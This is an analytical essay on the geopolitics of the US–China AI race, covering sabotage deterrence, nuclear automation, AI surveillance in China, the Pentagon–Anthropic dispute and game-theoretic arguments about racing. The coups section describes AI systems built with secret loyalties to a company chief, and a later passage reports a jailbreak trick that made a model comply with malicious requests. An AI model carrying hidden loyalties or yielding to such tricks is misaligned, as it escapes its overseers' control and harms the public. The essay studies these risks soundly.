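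Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to admit inspectors, yet a rival needs information from inspectors to make a precise threat. Without it, the rival would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres, and states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

A vague line can still deter somewhat. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. This comparison supports a weaker claim than the one Hendrycks and colleagues make. Uncertainty may make a state more careful about how fast it races without persuading it to stop.

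Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for instance at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor either more easily than a model's abilities. But the world would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI, and states would have to agree to do so before the danger was obvious.

### Would sabotage work?

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Abecassis notes that even this successful attack probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can also recover fairly easily from some kinds of damage, because they track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong.

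Physical attacks would have to hit many targets. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, says that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, however, considers computing power centralised enough to be fairly easy to sabotage, at least for now. A few very large data centres may matter more than hundreds of small ones, but a state that expected an attack could spread its work across more sites.

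In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's projects, and both carry on more slowly. He has not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in a game. He admits that this is a small sample, and the players were not risking anything real.

Abecassis concludes that delay alone would not deter a state that hoped to dominate the world. But a delay could still help its rival. If the rival is six months behind, a six-month delay wipes out the leader's advantage. Stealing the leader's model could have much the same effect without destroying anything. A state may therefore have good reason to commit sabotage even if the threat of it deters nobody. Attacks would then happen without bringing the stability that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

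### Would anyone strike a nuclear power?

China and the United States can each deter the attacks that MAIM relies on because both have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have when Stuxnet struck. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, especially if they were unsure that sabotage would work.

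Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. Data centres have already been attacked. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Those sites were outside American territory, so the bombings are weak evidence of how Washington would respond to an attack at home.

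Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

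The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That outcome need not lead to nuclear war, because the United States might move its work to better-protected sites, but it is a large risk for a plan meant to keep the peace. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and if each of the three were 20 points lower, the 25% chance would fall to 8%.

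In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue, in reply to the critics, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. That may be true, but states could respond in many ways that do not produce a stable balance, such as stealing the rival's models, speeding up their own work or attacking too late.

RAND researchers recommend almost the opposite of MAIM. The paper that Clark quotes proposes "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. It presents these measures as a way to avoid disaster however fast AI develops, rather than to win the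 race.

It is safer to build these defences early. A state that starts burying its data centres in the middle of a race may look as if it is preparing to break away, which gives its rival a reason to strike before the work is finished. If the critics are right that sabotage would not reliably stop a project, the defences also do little to weaken deterrence.

### Taiwan

A war might start over Taiwan, whose status was in dispute before the AI race began. China claims the island, and the United States has deliberately left unclear whether it would defend it. Taiwan's factories also make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

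As long as the United States and China both depend on Taiwan's chip factories, both would lose from a war that wrecked them. But if export controls keep China from buying the best chips, it has less to lose, and the damage would fall mainly on American developers. China might then see war as a way to slow its rival down.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more chips at home. Its AI industry would then be less exposed to a war over Taiwan, but Washington might also have less reason to defend the island. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, partly because the United States and China both care about Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips.

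An invasion of Taiwan would be obvious, which should make it easier to deter than a secret research project. But the war could spread beyond the island. Delaney notes that once fighting had started, Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish.

### Nuclear decisions by machine

As armed forces automate, leaders have less time to think in a crisis. A government may then be tempted to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. This could appeal most to a weak state that fears a sudden attack on its leaders, because automation would make its threat to retaliate more believable. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which was designed to retaliate if an attack destroyed the leadership.

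Such a system would be dangerous if it mistook a false alarm for an attack. It might also misread people. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war, could try to deceive the system. On the other hand, AI does not panic and might make some decisions more rational.

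In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle. Both commitments are political statements, not treaties, and cover only nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. A state could also keep the promise in form only. A president with a few minutes to respond to a machine's report of incoming missiles still makes the decision, but has little chance to check the report.

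### Would a faster race be steadier?

Kreps thinks that AI could make crises easier to manage and that reaching AGI sooner might be safer. In her view, the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when everyone expects powerful AI but nobody knows how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

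Her argument requires progress to be visible as well as fast. Governments and companies would need to let others see test results, the amount of computing power in use and similar signs, but they would not have to publish their code. AGI could then help leaders to understand one another. For example, it might predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would damage the economy of the country that imposed them. If rivals ran such simulations on shared assumptions, they would be less likely to misread each other's moves.

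In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself a danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and rapid change makes international crises likely. Speed also conflicts with openness. Kreps accepts that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. A government has more to lose by disclosing first when the race is close.

Openness would help most with misjudged strength and the security dilemma, but it would not solve the commitment problem. In the example of the declining state, both sides know exactly how power will shift, and one of them still attacks. Better information could even lead a state to attack sooner, if it showed that a rival was about to pull far ahead. Delaney recognises this risk, though he thinks openness would probably reduce the chance of war overall.

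To solve the commitment problem, a rising state would need some way to bind itself. Delaney suggests that AI might make lie detection good enough for leaders to prove that they intend to keep a treaty. A country could also train its AI to refuse to help overpower other nations. Its rivals would need to verify that the AI would refuse, and that its owners could not secretly retrain it.

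## Does the race strengthen totalitarian rule?

An AI that refused to help its owner overpower other countries might still help that owner control people at home. The fear that the race strengthens totalitarian rule combines three claims, some better supported than others. The first is that repression and the AI industry strengthen each other, and economists have found causal evidence of this in China. The second is that rivalry gives democracies reasons to copy what dictatorships do. This has happened before, but nobody has measured how far it applies to AI. The third and most alarming claim is that whoever wins the race could rule without limit, and the support for it is almost entirely theoretical.

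### Protests, police and facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese officials buy facial-recognition software in response to unrest, whether it helps them prevent further unrest, and whether the companies that sell it become more innovative.

The study combined three kinds of records. An international database of news reports listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. A government database of almost three million contracts showed which agencies had bought from China's 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and a software register showed what those companies later produced. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

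When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), local security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

That alone would not show that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has little to do with police budgets. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether a prefecture would have some too. When they counted only the unrest they could predict this way, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

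The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that the police used the software rather than buying it just to impress their superiors.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether the software worked by comparing how prefectures with more and less of it responded to weather that favours unrest. An extra standard deviation of facial recognition cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, from, say, eight extra incidents to six. Where the police had also built up their stock of cameras, the effect fell by at least half, but cameras without the software made no difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result is probably not due to modern,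 well-run cities having fewer protests.

The evidence that the software suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. Unlike the weather, the amount of software a police force already owns is not a matter of chance. The result is also only borderline statistically significant in the simplest version of the calculation. And a prefecture with fewer incidents may have just as many angry people, who have learned to stay at home.

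Within two years of winning its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for shops and other private customers. Companies that won such contracts also became three times as likely to start exporting, and those without contracts did not seem to suffer. The contracts probably helped partly because they can give a company access to government data, which it can use to improve its other products.

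Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can sustain each other. But they measured the effect in each direction separately, and the full cycle may be weaker than those results suggest. If facial recognition reduces unrest, officials may later buy less of the technology because they have less unrest to respond to. The economists also do not think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its success in AI rests mainly on repression.

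The finding may not apply to the AI race as most people now understand it. Police video helps companies train facial-recognition software, but it is of little use for training a model that writes code or proves theorems. Chinese developers of frontier models therefore probably gain much less from repression than facial-recognition companies did.

### Surveillance for export, and machines that read

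Exports could spread these methods to other countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that China is more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI. Autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it from China, particularly in years when they have domestic unrest. They show no such preference for China when they buy other advanced technologies, and their purchases from the United States show no similar pattern.

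The purchases also coincide with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but this is only a correlation. A government that is already becoming more authoritarian would want to buy surveillance tools and weaken its courts at the same time, even if neither caused the other.

Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in a square, and language models to analyse what people write, which may indicate what they think. Older censorship software blocks text that contains forbidden words, and Chinese internet users have long evaded it with puns and words that sound alike. A language model can recognise a complaint about a corrupt official even if the complaint contains no forbidden word.

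In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples that someone in China had assembled to teach a language model which content to flag. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers. A month earlier, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help fix a social media monitoring tool. The tool looked for calls to protest against Chinese human-rights abuses and seemed to run on a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama.

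These cases show that people are building such tools, but not how well the tools work or whether they have reduced dissent. No study of language models is comparable to the one on facial recognition. The most convincing reason for concern is the low cost of using models to monitor people. Epoch AI put the price of answering a hard science question at 0.04 cents. At that price per message, a government could have a model read a million messages for $400. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch a population of 16 million.

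### Why a democracy might follow

Dafoe lists privacy among the values that global economic competition is already eroding. A country that lets companies use medical records or police video gives them data that foreign competitors may lack. If rival countries do this, a government that protects its citizens' privacy may come to see that protection as a handicap.

The pressure is probably stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. If an enemy's drones choose their targets in a fraction of a second, an army that waits for a human decision could lose a battle. Watching one's own citizens does not help much against a foreign army.

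Domestic surveillance might help against foreign spies, and democracies have used that reason to justify it before. In 1956 the FBI began a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt the American Communist Party, which it regarded as an arm of the Soviet Union. It later used the same methods against civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King. The public found out in 1971, and in 1978 Congress required the government to get a court's approval for many kinds of surveillance. Rivalry with a dictatorship made the United States behave a little more like one, but the press, Congress and the courts were able to resist.

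AI could make legal limits on state surveillance less effective without anyone breaking the law. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an AI could analyse widely available information about every citizen and infer the most private details of their lives. An official may lawfully look up one person's address, purchases and public posts, but when lawmakers wrote the rules, nobody could do this for 300 million people at once.

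### The Pentagon and Anthropic

This gap in the law is central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

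That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

The Pentagon's main argument was that the government, not Anthropic, should decide how the military uses AI. A government official wrote, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, also said that Anthropic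 had proposed that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for the company's approval.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products an adversary might sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

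The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael was still exchanging draft contracts with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close here".

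### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but did not accept that it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so its case rested only on the claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

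Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, disagreed on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of vital technology keeps control over its lawful military uses.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which was hearing the case under the other law, had already taken a view closer to Thayer's. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one and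 found "ample support" for it, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

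The administration has sent mixed signals. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "We trust Anthropic", but Michael replied a day later that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Axios' *AI+ Government*, 2026). The Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

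### What the dispute says about rivalry

Both sides have a good argument about who should set the limits. In a democracy, Congress should decide whether the government may use AI to analyse everyone's data, and a company's chief executive has no mandate to do so. But Congress moves slowly, and a company does not have to sell a product for a purpose it considers dangerous. The strongest argument against the Pentagon is that, after Anthropic refused, it could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else. That would have settled the question of military control without threatening Anthropic's business with other customers.

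Anthropic's bans would also have protected the public less than the argument about them suggests. They existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the armed forces asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop them. If officials had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from the press.

The case is weak evidence that rivalry with China pushes democracies towards repression. The Pentagon's arguments were about command and trust. It asked for the removal of a rule against mass surveillance, but did not ask for permission to carry out such surveillance.

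The case is better evidence of how competition between companies can weaken one company's refusal. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its agreement had safeguards too, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". Whoever was right, a single company's refusal mostly changes who gets the contract. A limit that every supplier insisted on would have been harder to get around, though the Pentagon could still have used the Defense Production Act.

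### How dictators lose power

In a *lock-in*, nobody can remove those in power any more. People who fear this outcome begin their argument with what has brought down dictators so far.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, such as ministers and army officers, removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and public pressure for democracy another 30. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

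Most of these regimes were not totalitarian. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian rule has usually ended in other ways. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China became milder because new leaders chose to change course. AI could weaken each of the main checks on a ruler.

| Check | Example | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
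| Soldiers refuse orders | In August 1991, Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament | Autonomous weapons could take their place |
| A successor changes course | After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping opened up China's economy | An AI could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes |
| Foreign rivals intervene or set an example | Allied armies ended Nazi rule | A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no strong rivals |
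| The economy needs willing workers | Strikes helped to bring about Poland's partly free elections in 1989 | AI and robots could do the work |

Workers' power may matter most in the long run. Dafoe writes that technology has mostly favoured workers and liberal institutions over the past two centuries, but arguably only because new industries and armies needed them. A government that needs educated, motivated people has to offer them something in return. Some oil-rich states already offer their citizens few political rights, partly because their revenue comes from oil instead of taxes. A government that owned enough AI could also depend less on its people, though it would need robots for physical work.

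A ruler's death is a harder problem for AI to solve. It could enforce a dead ruler's instructions, but it would have to apply them to situations the ruler never imagined, and the officials who maintained it would have reasons to change the instructions. Caplan, who was not writing mainly about AI, worried more about medicine that would let a dictator live much longer.

Caplan thought foreign rivals were especially important because they can defeat a totalitarian state in war and show its people that others live better. East Germans could see this every evening on West German television. A totalitarian world government would face neither threat, so Caplan warned against creating a world government as a remedy for other dangers. He estimated a 5% chance that such a government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He had no data on such an event, so the figure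 mainly reflects how seriously he took it.

The race affects lock-in most by helping determine whether foreign rivals can still check a totalitarian government. If Arbel and Tokson are right that rivals soon copy each advance, no country will be able to remove all the others, and a close race helps keep power divided. But if one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, the foreign check disappears everywhere at once.

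Lock-in within a single country requires much less. North Korea's regime has survived a famine and two changes of leader without advanced AI. The checks in the table have never been reliable, and AI would only have to make an already durable kind of regime more durable.

### Seizing power with fewer people

A would-be ruler who needs few helpers is also harder to stop from taking power. Suppose a plot fails if any member refuses or talks, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that no one does is about 8% with 50 members (0.95⁵⁰) and 77% with five. This assumes that members decide independently, but one refusal often encourages others, which makes a large plot even more fragile.

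Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. They describe three ways in which AI could let a small group take over even a democracy:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person.
- Someone who helps to build an AI could give it a secret loyalty. An army might buy thousands of drones without knowing that they would obey a company's chief executive in a crisis.
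- A few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The danger therefore comes from companies and factions as well as from governments. A developer is especially well placed to build secret loyalties into a model, because its engineers train the model and outsiders find it hard to inspect. Sole access becomes more likely if a developer keeps its best model for itself, or if a government merges all the country's projects into one. A merger would reduce rivalry between companies, but fewer people would have to agree before someone could misuse the resulting AI.

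Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officials. His company is a party to the Pentagon dispute, but this rule would also limit what a developer could do with its own models.

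A model that refuses illegal orders would do some of what reluctant soldiers did in 1991, but it would also give much power to whoever decides what the model counts as illegal. If the developer decides, the government can reasonably complain, as the Pentagon did, that a private company has a veto. If the president's lawyers decide, the model may not constrain the president. Courts and legislatures would be better, but they would need a way to check what the model had learned.

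Insiders remove most dictators, so a ruler might be glad to replace a thousand officers with machines. But engineers have to maintain the machines, and if ten of them can change whom the machines obey, the ruler has to fear those ten more than any general. AI makes a regime permanent only if the ruler can be sure whom the AI will obey, and researchers cannot yet reliably check this even for their own models. A ruler might go ahead anyway, and the result could be a coup by an engineer or an AI that nobody controls.

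### Can a ruler trust the screen?

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace raised a different objection in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). Dictators find it hard to learn the truth because people are afraid to tell them. An AI system trained on what frightened people say and what censors allow will repeat the same falsehoods, which will seem more credible because they come from a machine. A ruler who trusts the system may make worse decisions than one who is aware of his own ignorance.

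Research on facial recognition somewhat supports this. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that China's central government benefits from press reports of local unrest because they reveal what local officials would prefer to hide. If surveillance prevents a protest, the central government also loses that information.

Bad information may make totalitarian rule more disastrous without making it much shorter. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain that people needed to survive. Tens of millions died in the famine. Mao lost some influence for a few years, but he was still in power when he died in 1976.

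AI can also help a regime's opponents. Dissidents can use it to translate foreign news, search leaked documents or write software that gets round censorship, and running an open-weight model on a laptop leaves no record with a company. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which earlier information technology, including social media and better communications, strengthened protest movements.

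But in a police state, the government has better access to AI than its opponents do. It has the data centres, the cameras and the power to arrest people for having banned software. Opponents also have to reach large numbers of strangers, any of whom may be an informer, while a surveillance system only has to find the organisers. AI will probably help opponents most in countries where the state does not yet control the internet, and least in the most repressive countries, where they most need help.

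### What experts and voters think

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and harm of 18 scenarios, including a shift of power in favour of authoritarianism.

Voters rated the scenarios as more likely and more harmful overall than experts did. In both groups, people who thought a rise in authoritarianism would be very harmful tended to think the same of a war between great powers. Experts also tended to link the harm from both to the harm from catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation.

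More than half of voters and more than half of experts wanted international bodies to manage the risks of advanced AI. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts preferred to leave this to technology companies, and voters were more wary of national governments than experts were. These answers are roughly consistent with a fear that either a company or a state could misuse AI, though respondents were not asked for their reasons.

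The results are weak evidence of how likely such a shift of power is. The experts had published at leading machine-learning conferences, so they understood AI but were not necessarily knowledgeable about dictatorships. Of the 8,000 people invited, those who replied may have been more worried than the rest, or more interested in the $50 gift card.

### Would there be repression without a race?

Protests in their own prefectures were enough to make China's police buy facial recognition. The best causal evidence about AI and repression is therefore about domestic politics, and it does not show that the race between states made anything worse.

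The race could still strengthen totalitarian rule in less direct ways. It lowers the price of AI for everyone, including secret police. It gives governments a reason to support companies that also sell surveillance tools, and to look for foreign customers who will come to depend on them. Officials can also use the race as an excuse to present domestic critics as helpers of a foreign enemy.

Researchers could test some of this with the method that Beraja and colleagues used. American export controls in October 2022 abruptly strained relations with China, for reasons unrelated to protests in any particular prefecture. If Chinese security agencies then bought more surveillance AI in places where there had been little protest, rivalry would be a plausible cause. The test would be imperfect, because large protests against China's Covid restrictions broke out the following month. It would also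 be possible only if China's government still publishes the necessary contract records.

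## Is it safer to win the race or to limit it?

If a totalitarian state could use AI to make its rule permanent, its opponents have a reason to get ahead of it, but hurrying makes accidents and war more likely. Some writers conclude that democracies must win the race, and others that every country should slow down. A third group thinks there is much less of a race between states than Americans have been told.

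### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for winning in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owners complete military dominance, and thought the survival of the free world would be at stake. As Rendall and colleagues explain, he also thought a healthy lead could improve safety, because the leading country could use part of it to do extra work on alignment. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

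The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, sought a different victory, one the United States could achieve without building superintelligence. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI. According to Transformer, David Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack".

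Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) sets out the company's case through two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling its models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by using them more widely in its economy and armed forces.

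Anthropic argues that a close race between the United States and China is bad for safety because companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models sooner, and governments would be afraid to regulate them. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When CAISI's testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed if the United States has a large lead.

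Anthropic competes in the race, and its proposals would deny chips to Chinese rivals and promote American AI abroad. Its argument about close races may still be right, and many of its critics would agree with that argument. But its claim that a lead of one to two years is within reach is a forecast, and the company would profit from an attempt to gain that lead.

### Could a lead be spent on safety?

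A lead over China would give safety researchers more time only if American companies used it to slow down. Suppose three American developers are within two months of one another and 18 months ahead of China. If one of them stopped for six months, it would still be about a year ahead of China but would fall behind both of its American rivals. The lead would therefore be useful for safety only if a law or agreement bound all three.

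The government would also have to want to use its lead this way. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed it would, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

Keeping a large lead could also be difficult. Katzke and Futerman argue that if an American project tries to build superintelligence, China can keep up by stealing its research, or has more reason to attack if it can't. Theft is a real possibility. According to *Against racing to AGI*, people generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop a determined, well-resourced state.

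Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that a country is most likely to gain a decisive lead if its AI improves extremely fast, but its researchers would then have very little time to learn to control each new system. If AI improves gradually, they argue, rivals will see the lead coming and can catch up or interfere. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan but matters less for Anthropic's, because Anthropic expects the contest to continue with no end point. Katzke and Futerman also accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

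Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only to developers who are able to stop. Tests can show that a company's next model will be too powerful to control, but that is no use if the company has to build the model anyway. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn most from the newest models and can also use them as assistants. That is a good argument against stopping too early, but it applies mainly to technical problems. Preventing a war or keeping AI away from terrorists also takes laws and negotiations, which AI cannot speed up nearly as much.

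### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

People who want to race often assume that a rival would exploit any restraint. They see the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view but illustrate it with the payoffs below. Each number is one country's payoff, and its rival faces the same choice.

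| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

These payoffs leave out the risk that a country builds superintelligence and then loses control of it. Suppose the chance of this is 50% whenever either country races, and that losing control has a payoff of 0, the same as being dominated by the rival. The payoff from racing alone then falls from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1.

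| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a *trust dilemma*. Each country now prefers to hold back if its rival does, because 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if its rival races, because 1 is more than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

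With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma when the chance of losing control passes 25%. At 25%, racing alone is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, the same as mutual restraint. The threshold is lower if winning is less valuable. If racing alone and keeping control were worth 3.2 instead of 4, the threshold would be just over 6%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, so they cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3. Because of the danger, they also cut each country's payoff to 1 when both race. But these two changes don't quite produce a trust dilemma. Racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is still better if the rival races, so a country would never do worse by racing than by holding back. Their case becomes stronger if a country that races alone also risks disaster, because its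 payoff then falls below 3. They also argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, which a table of fixed payoffs cannot show.

### How much trust is enough?

In the trust dilemma above, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman use the same payoffs, except that mutual restraint is worth 10. The threshold then falls to about 11%, which is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

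That result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, the country has to be about 58% sure that its rival will hold back too. An American government that expected permanent Chinese domination might choose a value even lower than −10, and would then want very good inspections.

Katzke and Futerman also show why a government might race even if it took the danger seriously. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, it would stop, by the same reasoning.

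Both governments would have to worry about losing control. If American leaders think the risk is zero while Chinese leaders put it at 50%, the first table applies to the United States and the second to China. The United States will race whatever China does, so China will race too, even though it would prefer mutual restraint.

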